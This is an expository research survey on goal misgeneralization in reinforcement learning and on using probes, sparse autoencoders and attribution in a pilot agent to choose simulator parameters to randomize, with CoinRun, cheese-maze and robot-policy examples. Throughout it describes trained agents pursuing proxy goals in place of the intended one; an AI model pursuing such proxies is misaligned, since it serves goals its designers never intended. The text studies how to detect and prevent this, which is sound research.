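# From features inside a trained agent to environment parameters to randomize

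## The problem: from a direction in a network to a setting in a simulator

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives observations of its surroundings, chooses actions and collects a numerical reward that its designers define. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's neural network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. This takes a great many attempts, and most of the early ones are bad, so designers often train agents in a simulator, such as a video game, a grid maze or a physics engine that models a robot and the floor under it.

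### Proxies and goal misgeneralization

Reward can separate two goals only in situations where the goals call for different behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) rewarded a simulated mouse for reaching a piece of cheese, which was in the upper right corner of every training maze. Going to the cheese and going to the corner therefore earned the same reward. When they then put the cheese in random places, the mouse competently went to the corner and ignored the cheese. The corner had become a proxy, something that goes along with reward in training and that the agent pursues or relies on in place of what its designers intended. When an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a proxy, the failure is called goal misgeneralization. The best-known case is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent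 ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin that earned the reward.

Langosco and colleagues give two preconditions. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and a proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but stop correlating with it later. Nearly every realistic task meets both. Whether the agent learns to pursue the proxy depends on what is easy for its network to learn, and proxies are often simpler than the real goal or rewarded more frequently along the way.

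An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case found "in the wild" in which an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, an expert bot that knew the order moved about beside the agent, and the agent learned to follow it. When paired instead with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, and kept following it even though it could observe that it was losing reward at one sphere after another.

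### Domain randomization and its price

Designers already have a standard tool against agents that lean on the peculiarities of one simulated world. Domain randomization means training across many random values of chosen simulator settings. *Physical AI* (2026) writes the objective, in slightly fuller notation, as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\,[\,J(\pi_\theta;\xi)\,]$$

where $\xi$ is a list of simulator settings, $p$ is the distribution from which the simulator draws them, $\pi_\theta$ is the agent with network weights $\theta$, and $J$ is the total reward that the agent can expect under those settings. The designers' decisions all sit in $p$: which settings vary, how far, and whether they vary independently of one another.

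According to *Active Domain Randomization* (2019), designers hope that "randomizing everything that might vary" will make the real world look like one more variation. But *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that more randomization makes optimization harder and often requires many more training samples. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) found that its own agents needed more samples too. A policy that has to cope with widely different physics may also become cautious everywhere, according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), which adds that implausible combinations of settings "can also teach the wrong invariances".

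Designers therefore choose which parameters to randomize mostly by experience. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes a general-purpose robot simulator that can vary friction, gravity, mass, surface materials, lighting and background textures, among other things. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports that its team's earlier randomization needed a lot of manual tuning, and it automates the widening of the ranges. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) randomizes far fewer parameters than an earlier project, over wider intervals, to keep the tuning manageable. It reports that randomizing the actuator gains brought no clear benefit, but calls this judgement heuristic. All of this work aims at the gap between simulated and real physics or appearance, where an engineer has a fair idea of what might be off. Proxies are harder to anticipate because they come from two things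 that happen to occur together.

### Factors and parameters

An environment factor is any aspect of the environment that could be different, whether or not the simulator can change it. An environment parameter is a setting in the simulator or level generator that controls one or more factors. An environment can have many factors but few parameters. Much of this research uses Procgen, a suite of 16 small video games (the cheese maze is a modified Procgen game), which generates levels that differ in layout, obstacles and difficulty. But Tan, Wang and Wang (2023) note in *C-Procgen* that a user could set little more than a level number and an easy or hard mode. In the game *leaper*, for example, the number of lanes was a factor without a parameter, because it changed from level to level and no setting controlled it.

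Tan and colleagues rewrote the generators to expose more than 200 parameters across the 16 games, and listed "parameter overload" as a drawback of their work. Seed-only control is common elsewhere. Of the 55 environments in the 2021 survey, 21 rely at least partly on generators that turn a random seed into a level. When the seed is the only control, anyone who wants to study one factor must either label the generated levels or modify the generator.

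Designers thus have either too few parameters or too many, and the list may omit the one that matters. For example, a maze generator that always draws a dish under the cheese may have parameters for the size of the maze, the density of the walls and the position of the cheese. It would have none for the distance from dish to cheese, because whoever wrote the generator never thought of it as something that could vary. The correlation comes from a line of code or a habit of whoever built the levels.

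### The four steps

One proposed way to find such correlations is to train a pilot agent, a small or briefly trained agent that researchers study before the full training run, and look inside its network for what it relies on. Using those findings to improve the full training run takes four steps.

1. **Find a feature.** Researchers run the pilot agent and record its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes each observation. In these they search for a feature: a direction, or a small group of directions, that varies with something in the input or the behaviour. They may use a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a chosen quantity from the activations, or a sparse autoencoder, which learns a set of directions without labels. What passes to the next step is a vector, with the recorded inputs on which it is strongest.
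2. **Label it.** A person or a language model looks at those inputs and writes down what they have in common, for instance "dish". What passes on is a word or a phrase.
3. **Match the label to a parameter.** Someone who knows the simulator looks for the setting that corresponds to the phrase and picks a range of values. What passes on is a parameter with a distribution over its values.
4. **Check the separation.** The designers randomize the parameter and measure whether the proxy still goes along with reward. If it no longer does, they have a new training distribution for the full run. If it still does, they go back to the matching or to the label.

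Each handover loses information. The label "dish" describes what makes the feature strong, but it omits the vector and most of the recorded inputs. It also never included the reason dishes and reward occur together, which is what the matching step needs most. That reason is a fact about the level generator, so it can't be found by reading the network, however carefully.

### Breaking the link

The parameter to randomize is therefore the one that breaks the link between the feature and reward, even if a different parameter produces the feature.

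Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built the maze with the dish as an experiment called Cheese on a Dish in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. The mouse earns a point for reaching the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the dish. Suppose that a pilot agent has trained only on levels where the two share a square, and that researchers find a feature in its network that is strong whenever a dish is in view. Randomizing the dish's colour or shape, the obvious parameters because they act on the feature, leaves the reward for going to the dish unchanged. The full-scale agent sees red dishes and blue dishes, each with cheese on it, and may well become better at recognizing dishes. Randomizing the position of the cheese achieves no more if the generator moves the dish along with it. Leaving the dish out of half the levels helps somewhat, because an agent that looks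 only for dishes does badly there. But an agent could go to the dish when there is one and to the cheese when there is none, earn full reward in every training level, and still go to the wrong square when the two are apart. An agent loses reward for preferring the dish only in levels that put the dish and cheese in different places.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this into a definition. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

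$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\;\subseteq\;\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the level (no longer for network weights), $R$ for the true goal, $\tilde R$ for the proxy, and $V$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under either goal. Such levels never provide a training signal against pursuing the proxy well, however much they differ in other respects. Langosco and colleagues had observed this in practice. Procgen levels are diverse by design, but their agents still misgeneralized, and they concluded that "diversity of a different sort is needed".

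A proxy goal can survive training when too few levels distinguish it from the true goal. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that do, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average shortfall is at most $\alpha$. Real training stops short of the optimum, within some $\varepsilon$ of it. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can stop at the proxy policy. The theorem shows only that this can happen, but it did happen in the experiments. With ordinary domain randomization, agents in Cheese on a Dish learned the true goal once about 1% of levels separated it from the dish. Two other environments, one with the cheese usually in a corner and one with keys and chests, needed around 10%. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studies language-model agents that learned to call a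 tool whenever a superficial cue appeared in the prompt, and reports that these shortcuts largely disappeared once the correlation between cue and task fell below roughly 80%. A share of levels and the strength of a correlation are different measures, so these results don't establish a common threshold.

The range over which a parameter is randomized matters as well as the choice of parameter. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region, the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The right parameter can also describe a different object from the one the feature represents. The corner is a fixed part of the maze, so breaking its link with the cheese requires moving the cheese.

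An example from Shah and colleagues is more striking because the useful parameter has no visible connection with the proxy. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent gains reward for apples, loses reward when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are nearly always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. A researcher who looked inside such an agent might expect to find a feature for shields and would then look for a shield parameter. But changing the number or look of the shields would have left the monsters in place, so collecting shields would still have been useful. Lengthening the training episodes fixed the problem. Agents trained on 100-step episodes experienced stretches without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents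 trained on the full 200 steps.

Undirected noise is a poor substitute. In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) built a driving task in which traffic was heavy by day and light at night because of human activity that the agent does not observe. They then changed this pattern and scored each agent relative to what a standard agent earned in the original task. The standard agent fell to 0.56, and two agents trained with random perturbations of the state did no better, at 0.54 and 0.55. An agent whose training data had single state variables swapped between samples, so that brightness no longer predicted traffic, reached 0.99. Part of that gain came from a causal model of the environment that the method also learns. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that swapping sometimes severs a true cause from its effect, and they tested it only on low-dimensional states, not on camera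 images.

### A proposal in parts

The full chain, from a feature in a pilot agent to a parameter in the main run, is a proposal, and researchers have mostly tested its parts separately. Langosco and colleagues and Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that separating levels can work, but they planted the proxies themselves and did not need to look for them inside a network. In their theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues do assume that designers do not know the proxy in advance and can train on distinguishing levels once someone has identified them. The first three steps of the chain are one possible way to identify those levels. Dai and colleagues applied interpretability tools to agents trained with and without visual randomization, so the inspection came after the randomization. They found that inspection by eye did not always agree with quantitative measures.

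The closest related work is a driving system described in *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The method freezes a trained policy and uses attribution, which divides a network's output among its inputs, to map which parts of each camera image drive the policy's steering. A second policy then trains on images with altered colour, texture and lighting. It outperformed a baseline trained with unguided randomization in simulation and on small real vehicles. The method doesn't label features or select simulator parameters, and it uses the map for the opposite purpose, protecting the regions the first policy relies on and perturbing the rest. This makes sense if the first policy relies on lane markings, but if it relied on a proxy, the method would protect the proxy from the changes that might expose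 it.

The chain also depends on the pilot agent learning the same proxy as the agent trained after it, which may not happen. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees that grow back more slowly as fewer remain. Early in training it destroyed nearly the whole forest, and it learned to leave enough trees standing only after a long period of almost no reward. A pilot stopped at its first peak in reward would have revealed a proxy that further training removed. In *Spurious Tool Use*, agents may have become more susceptible to false cues as they got better at using the tool, so a weak pilot could also miss a shortcut that a stronger agent would learn.

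## What visualization, probes and sparse dictionaries deliver

Every method for finding a feature starts from the activations of one layer. Researchers treat these as a point in a space with one dimension per activation, and look for directions in that space. The methods differ in what researchers must supply to find a direction, and in how much they then know about the situations in which the feature is strong.

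### Optimized images and recorded examples

Feature visualization is one way to learn what a neuron responds to. It starts from an image of random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to make a chosen neuron, or group of neurons, more active. The result is a synthetic picture, and producing it requires only the network and a choice of neurons. The technique works well on networks that classify photographs.

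In 2020, researchers applied feature visualization to an agent trained on CoinRun for about two billion steps. Beyond the first layer, they got only featureless clouds of colour. They changed how far the image moved at random between steps, penalized extreme colours, tried a different optimization target, retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated artwork, and added noise to the images, but none of this had a noticeable effect. They think this is because CoinRun requires little visual skill. An agent can recognize the game's objects from small configurations of pixels, and such shortcuts work on the images the game draws but behave unpredictably on the much larger set of images that the optimization searches.

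Even a sharp feature visualization would reveal little about the simulator, because the search includes images the simulator could never render. The visualization describes the network, but it doesn't show which situations in the environment activate the feature strongly.

Recorded examples don't have this problem. The CoinRun researchers sampled a few thousand observations from the agent's play and recorded the activations of one layer. They then applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of non-negative numbers as the product of two much smaller ones, summarizing the layer's many channels in a few directions. For each direction, they displayed the image patches that activated it most strongly. They could describe most of the 16 directions plainly, for example as a buzzsaw, a step or the left end of a platform. A few were ambiguous, including one labeled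 "Left end of platform or bottom/right of screen?" When the team repeated the search separately for each position on the screen, they found that a direction for coins also responded to the display of the agent's speed in the corner.

Top-activating examples are the output most directly tied to the environment. Each one is a real situation from a level, so a researcher can return to that level and, where the generator exposes its settings, read off the values that produced it. But the examples can only show combinations that occurred in training. If the cheese lies on a dish in every level, every top-activating example for either a dish feature or a cheese feature shows both objects.

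### Probes

A probe approaches the network from the other side. Researchers choose a quantity, record its value alongside the activations, and fit a simple model that predicts one from the other. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, use ridge regression, whose standard form is

$$\min_{w,\,b}\;\sum_i \left(y_i - w\cdot x_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

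Here $x_i$ is the activation vector for observation $i$, $y_i$ is the recorded value of the quantity, $w$ is the direction the regression finds, $b$ is a constant, and $\lambda$ sets a penalty that keeps $w$ small. Fitting gives the direction $w$ and a score for how well $w$ predicts $y$ on observations not used in the fit. The values of $y$ are very easy to get for any quantity the simulator tracks, and the direction is already labeled with the quantity it was fitted to predict.

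Probes often succeed at reading information from a model's activations. OpenVLA is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier researchers read object positions and actions from OpenVLA's activations with over 90% accuracy at most layers.

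Someone has to choose $y$ before fitting a probe, so probes can support a suspicion about a proxy but can't discover one that nobody suspects. For example, a designer who suspects that the mouse goes to the dish can record the dish's position and test whether the network represents it. If the designer never thinks of the dish, probes for other variables won't reveal it.

Even the support that a probe provides is weaker than it looks when the data come from the training levels. Suppose the designer fits one probe for the position of the dish and another for the position of the cheese. The dish and cheese share a square in training, so both regressions have the same $y$ and return the same $w$, and a high score for "dish" is also a high score for "cheese". The probes differ only on levels that separate the two objects, and anyone who has built such levels already suspects that the dish matters.

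A high score also doesn't show that the agent uses the quantity. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to read every item on a list of facts about a physical robot and its task, such as whether the hand holds the pot. Their median scores for the main part of the network were 0.998 and 0.992 on two tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When every fact on a list is readable, readability can't identify the one that the policy pursues. In simulation, they also found that the direction that predicts a decision can differ from the direction that causes it. One feature was active when the robot policy π0.5 was about to move its arm one way, but when they held that feature at a high value, the share of steps in that direction fell from 0.36 to 0.06. Directions from supervised probes showed the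 same inversion. Grant and colleagues guard against a related error by removing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether behaviour changes.

### Sparse autoencoders

Reading a layer's numbers one at a time seldom works, because a network usually represents more quantities than a layer has numbers. Each quantity has its own direction, and the directions overlap, so any single number mixes parts of many quantities. This arrangement is called superposition. Researchers who don't know what to look for therefore need a method that proposes directions by itself.

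A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature strengths $z_1,\dots,z_m$, mostly zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from them. The standard form, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give it, is

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, d_j, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j$$

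where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, usually of length 1, $b$ is a constant vector, and no $z_j$ is negative. The first term of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The second charges for every active feature in proportion to its strength. Without that charge, the autoencoder could rebuild the vector perfectly with a meaningless mixture of everything. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active and a rougher copy. A common variant called TopK drops the charge and keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each vector.

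Ahmed and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on a layer of OpenVLA whose activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions. On one group of tasks, about fifty features were active for each vector, and together they left 19.5% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

A sparse dictionary is trained only on activations, without a list of candidate quantities, so it can include features for things the researcher didn't suspect. The result is a set of unnamed directions and the strength of each one on each input. To learn how a feature relates to the environment, the researcher looks at its top-activating examples.

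The loss has no term for reward, behaviour or the environment. One consequence for anyone looking for proxies is that a dictionary can merge things that always occur together. Suppose the mouse's network has perpendicular directions for the dish and the cheese, and both are always active at strength 1 in training. A dictionary with a separate feature for each has a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. A dictionary with one feature halfway between them, at strength $\sqrt{2}$, reconstructs the vector equally well with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$, so minimizing the loss merges the two. In the TopK variant, the merged feature takes up one of the $k$ places instead of two. A dictionary fitted only on the training levels is therefore likely to contain a single feature for "dish with cheese", even if the network keeps the two apart. Grant and colleagues describe this situation in robot policies,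 where an object and its position in training vary together in every learned feature, so changing one such feature can't show which of the two the policy follows.

A small reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee that the dictionary has kept what matters for behaviour. The loss penalizes errors of the same size equally in every direction, although some directions strongly affect the next action and others hardly at all. Grant and colleagues demonstrated this on π0.5, which plans fifty small movements at a time and keeps a separate activation vector for each. When they averaged the fifty vectors, ran the average through a sparse autoencoder and put the result back into the network, the error was at most 5% of the variation, but the policy's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3% because the average no longer distinguished approaching an object from handling it.

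### One quantity, many features

Features and parameters don't pair up one to one, in large part because some quantities are continuous, so matching them takes more than comparing two lists. The position of a block on a table is one parameter, or one for each axis. A sparse autoencoder can represent that position with a single feature only if the activations move along a straight line as the block moves, but they often trace a curve.

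*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates this with a helix. A helix winds through three dimensions, but a single number, the distance along the curve, is enough to locate any point on it. Each feature of a sparse autoencoder can only add more or less of one fixed direction, so the autoencoder covers the helix with many features, each active on a short arc. A researcher reading their top-activating examples would see a separate fact in each ("block near the left edge", "block left of centre") and would have to work out that they all describe one quantity.

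Block-sparse featurizers enlarge the unit. Each feature becomes a small group of directions that is active or inactive as a whole:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} z_g D_g$$

Here $z_g$ is a list of $b$ numbers instead of a single strength, and $D_g$ holds the $b$ directions of block $g$. At most $k$ blocks can be active at once. The size of $z_g$ shows how strongly the feature is present, and its position within the block shows the value of the quantity. One block of three directions can represent the whole helix. With $b=1$ the method is an ordinary TopK autoencoder, which allows a controlled comparison.

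The paper ran that comparison on MolmoAct2, another vision-language-action model, with about 52 million activation vectors from 45,344 robot episodes. For each of ten quantities, including gripper position and progress through the episode, it trained a probe on every feature separately and kept the best score. Blocks scored higher than ordinary features, most clearly in the middle and later layers, and removing a block changed the predicted movement more. Part of this advantage comes from the blocks' size, since a block of three gives the probe three numbers and removing it takes more away.

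A further test was less favourable. The paper edited features so that the robot would reach for a different object from the one in its instruction, and measured how much of the effect of swapping the full activations the edit reproduced. At the point where the network reads out the action, a single block achieved 99.7% and a single ordinary feature 98.2%. In the part that processes the camera image, about 20 blocks achieved 84.6%, while about 36 ordinary features achieved 97.3%. Counted in individual numbers, those blocks make the larger edit, about 61 against 36. Blocks seem better at keeping a continuous quantity in one piece, which is what a search for a matching parameter needs, but they aren't better at everything. (The paper also uses them to choose training data to mask, a different remedy from changing the simulator.)

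Conversely, one feature can depend on many settings. Swann and colleagues found a feature in π0.5 that is active when the gripper is directly above the object it is about to grasp. That event depends on where the object lies, where the camera is and what the robot has just done. The number of features that correspond to one parameter also depends partly on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. Paulo and Belrose (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that a single feature in a small dictionary may be replaced by several more specific ones in a larger dictionary.

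### Varied training and readable features

The CoinRun researchers found that readable features clustered in the third of the network's five convolutional layers (the layers that process the image). This layer locates objects, which CoinRun rearranges from level to level. Lower layers seemed mostly to have memorized the game's few colour patterns. Higher layers seemed to contain mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher, in a game whose few rules never change. The researchers proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network usually develops readable features for the kinds of thing (pixel patterns, objects, rules) that vary enough during training, and not for the others. They reason that training does not push a network to learn a general feature when memorizing is enough.

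To test the idea, they trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with two networks for each size. Two researchers then independently judged whether each of eight features per network consistently picked out the same kind of object, and whether its effect on the network's forecast of success made sense. A background object, for instance, should have no effect. The table averages the two networks at each size.

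| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable, rater 1 | Features judged interpretable, rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 34% | 6% |
| 300 | 67% | 18% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 13% | 16% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 34% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 72% | 64% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 83% | 87% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 94% | 74% |

The trend is strong, but the measurements behind it are crude. On one of the networks trained on 100 levels, the first rater judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the second 8.75%. Averaging also hides some disagreement. For one network trained on 10,000 levels, the first rater's figure was 90% and the second's was 56%. The raters did not see how many levels each network had trained on, but they could sometimes guess. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which biases the result towards it. The team called the numbers illustrative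 and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

If the hypothesis holds, proxies will be hard to find in narrow environments, which are the most likely to produce them but also produced the least readable networks. The network trained on only 100 levels shows both problems. Its forecast of success rose smoothly through each level, which suggested that it had memorized how long every level takes, and the features behind the forecast focused on irrelevant background objects. Both are clearly proxies, but a researcher would have struggled to name them.

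An environment can, however, vary widely in layout and still keep one relation fixed, as CoinRun does by always putting the coin at the end of the level. An agent trained there can have a readable feature for coins and still ignore the coin. If the hypothesis holds, the objects would be easy to read, but the fixed relation between them, which gives rise to the proxy, would be hard to read. Designers can make a pilot agent more readable by training it on thousands of levels, which takes more compute, but extra levels from the same generator keep that relation fixed.

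### Memorized or general features in robot policies

A similar question about memorization has led to a dispute over vision-language-action models. Swann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on π0.5 and OpenVLA and asked whether each feature was general (active for the same kind of event across many scenes) or memorized (tied to one episode or scene). They described each feature by four statistics: the share of episodes in which it activates, how many times it switches on, how strongly it activates, and how long it stays on. They labelled thirty features by hand, fifteen of each kind, and used them to train a classifier to label the rest.

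The classifier labeled few features general. In π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 130 tasks, it counted 188 of 7,175 features as general, or 2.6%. In the same model fine-tuned on DROID, a collection of real robot recordings with 1,545 tasks, it counted 719 of 6,649, or 10.8%. In OpenVLA it counted 42 of 9,389, or less than 0.5%. More varied data thus went with more general features, as the diversity hypothesis predicts, although Swann and colleagues scored generality while the CoinRun raters scored readability. A feature can be readable without being general. Swann and colleagues judged 95 of 120 randomly sampled features interpretable, so most of the memorized features were interpretable too, but as particular scenes.

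The percentages depend heavily on the classifier. The researchers trained it on thirty examples from one layer per dataset, excluding every ambiguous case, and then applied it to features in all the other layers. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that it classifies some general features as memorized, and they recommend comparing the percentages between models instead of taking any of them at face value.

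Ahmed and colleagues argue that the finding comes from how the dictionary was built. Before training, Swann and colleagues averaged the activations for a whole camera frame, including its image patches, instruction words and planned movements, into one vector. They also described features from the episodes on which they were active, without testing the descriptions on other episodes. Ahmed and colleagues instead trained on every vector separately and kept a feature's name only if it held on episodes not used to choose it. For π0.5 in simulation, 42 to 53 concepts per task had at least one feature whose name passed this test. The same procedure gave 13 to 16 concepts for a layer's raw activations and 8 to 11 for random directions.

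Grant and colleagues found that averaging the planned movements destroyed π0.5's performance, which supports the complaint about averaging. The same averaging didn't affect SmolVLA, another robot policy, so the complaint doesn't apply to every model.

But the two sides have measured different things. Swann and colleagues report the share of a dictionary's features that are general, while Ahmed and colleagues report how many concepts from a list have at least one dependable feature. A dictionary with thousands of features could contain fifty dependable ones and still consist mostly of features for memorized scenes. The threshold for naming a feature is also lenient, because the feature must be right 90% of the time when it is active but need only be active on 5% of the occasions when the concept applies. And the list is fixed in advance, so a feature for an unlisted proxy gets no name. Probes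 have the same limitation, but at an earlier stage.

Some evidence of memorization doesn't depend on any dictionary. Grant and colleagues recorded the activations of π0.5 during one task and injected them into the network while it faced a different scene with a different instruction. The arm followed the path of the recorded task 99.6% of the time across 1,968 episodes. They conclude that the network stores movements tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace. The injection alone is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it overwrote the last two layers before the output at every step, which left the policy little ability to adapt. However, other researchers they cite found that moving the objects slightly cut the success of π0.5 on LIBERO from over 90% to at most 38%. These policies seem to use an object's training position as a proxy for the object, and a better dictionary would not change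 that.

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) has since adopted the four statistics of Swann and colleagues, plus three more, to classify features across several kinds of robot model. It trains sparse autoencoders on the grounds that probes alone give no common set of features for comparing two models.

### Random seeds and random baselines

A suspicious feature found in one dictionary may be missing from another trained on the same activations, because the features a dictionary learns depend partly on the random seed used to initialize it. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of dictionaries on language models with the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They matched the features of the two dictionaries to maximize overall similarity, and counted a feature as shared if it and its match pointed in nearly the same direction in both the encoder and the decoder. For a dictionary of 131,000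 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. For a smaller dictionary on a much smaller model, 42% were shared, and after nine seeds about 35% of features still had no counterpart in any other dictionary.

Many of the unmatched features were interpretable, so a single dictionary leaves out interpretable features that another run would have included. Larger dictionaries agreed less across runs, and dictionaries trained with the penalty on feature strength agreed more than those trained with TopK. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not an inventory of the features the network really has.

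Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the probability that a feature similar to a given one reappears in another run. The stable features carried most of what was needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones mattered little individually and responded mostly to rare, superficial patterns in the text. But a group of unstable features often covered a small region of the activation space that recurred from run to run, with each run dividing it differently, so these features weren't pure noise. This resembles the helix, where the curve stays the same and the arcs can fall anywhere, and it is a reason to compare blocks or regions across seeds instead of single features.

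Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual quality scores could distinguish a trained dictionary from a partly random one. In some of their dictionaries, either the feature directions or the patterns that activate the features stayed at their random starting values. In others, the directions could move only a little. On language models, these dictionaries scored close to fully trained ones on every measure. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, and 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of how well single features correspond to known concepts. Because the rest of each dictionary still learned from the model's activations, the result is stronger evidence against the scores than against the dictionaries. It shows that a dictionary can get a high interpretability score even if training hasn't found the network's own features.

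They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, about twenty active at a time, so that they could check which directions a dictionary recovered. When some directions were much more common than others, as happens in real networks, four types of dictionary each explained 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and TopK, the best, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were the most frequent ones. A dictionary therefore has a good chance of learning a feature for a proxy that appears in nearly every training level, but it may learn none for a cue that appears in one level in a hundred, even if the agent follows that cue every time.

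The robot dictionaries of Ahmed and colleagues look more consistent across training runs. Two dictionaries trained on OpenVLA from different random starts shared 81 to 83% of their named features, and 73% of these had the same name in both. These figures cover only features that had already passed a test for precision and frequency, whereas Paulo and Belrose counted every feature in the dictionary. Ahmed and colleagues also trained with the strength penalty, which gives more repeatable results. The two sets of numbers are therefore compatible, because the features worth naming may well recur while most of the rest do not.

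The dictionaries' advantage over simpler baselines varies by model. On OpenVLA, individual neurons, raw activation values, random directions and a dictionary trained on an untrained copy of the policy produced no valid names. On a third model, LingBot-VLA, raw activation values came close to the dictionary for concepts about the arm's next movement, with 25 against the dictionary's 28 or 29 on one task, but the dictionary kept a clear lead for concepts about the robot's current state. These baselines don't include the partly frozen dictionary that Korznikov and colleagues recommend as a check, so it is still unclear how one would perform on a robot policy.

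All of this evidence on dictionaries comes from language models and from robot policies that learned largely from recorded demonstrations. The CoinRun agent, which learned by trial and error in a simulator, is much closer to a pilot agent, but researchers found its features by matrix factorization and attribution.

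## CoinRun: a coin feature in an agent that ignores the coin

One team labeled a coin feature inside a CoinRun agent, and another team later moved the coin. This is the best-documented test of how much a correct-looking label helps a designer choose what to vary.

CoinRun comes from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the far left of each level and must pass obstacles that kill it on contact to reach a single coin at the far right. A level ends when the agent dies, collects the coin, or has played for 1,000 time steps, and only the coin earns a reward. The generator always puts the coin at the end of the level and has no parameter for its position. Collecting the coin, reaching the wall at the end, and moving right therefore earn the same reward in every level.

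### Finding the coin feature

The agent that researchers examined in 2020 has two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each of nine actions. The value function estimates future reward. The coin is the only reward, so this estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level, with a small discount for each step it takes. The part of the network that chooses actions is called the actor, the part that estimates value is called the critic, and they share every layer but the last. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimate to judge whether an action turned out better than expected, but the agent doesn't use it to choose actions during play.

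The researchers wanted to know which activations accounted for the critic's value estimate on a given frame. They split the network at the layer that locates objects. If $A(x)$ is that layer's activations on observation $x$, and $F$ is the rest of the network up to the value output, then the estimate is $V(x) = F(A(x))$. A simple way to assign credit is to multiply each activation by its gradient, the change in value per unit of change in that activation. This can fail when an activation's effect levels off. Suppose the value rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, and then stays flat. At an activation of 2 the gradient is zero, so the activation gets no credit, although it has raised the value by 1.

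Integrated gradients, the method the researchers chose, averages the gradient along the whole path from zero:

$$\text{attribution}(x) = \left(\int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\, d\alpha\right) \odot A(x)$$

Here $\alpha$ scales all the activations together from nothing up to their actual strength, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is ½ and the credit is ½ × 2 = 1. The entries of the result always add up to $V(x) - F(0)$, which means that the method divides up the whole difference between the estimate for this frame and the estimate for a silent layer. (In practice the researchers approximated the integral with ten steps.)

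Each entry belongs to one position in the frame and one of the layer's 32 channels. Positive entries raise the estimate of success, and negative entries lower it. The researchers reduced these entries to a handful of features in five steps.

1. They computed the attributions for a few thousand frames from the agent's play.
2. They put all of them in one table, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel.
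3. They split the positive and negative parts into separate rows, because non-negative matrix factorization accepts no negative numbers.
4. They factorized the table, which gave a few directions across the channels and a record of how much each direction contributes at each position.
5. They labeled each direction by hand from its top-activating examples.

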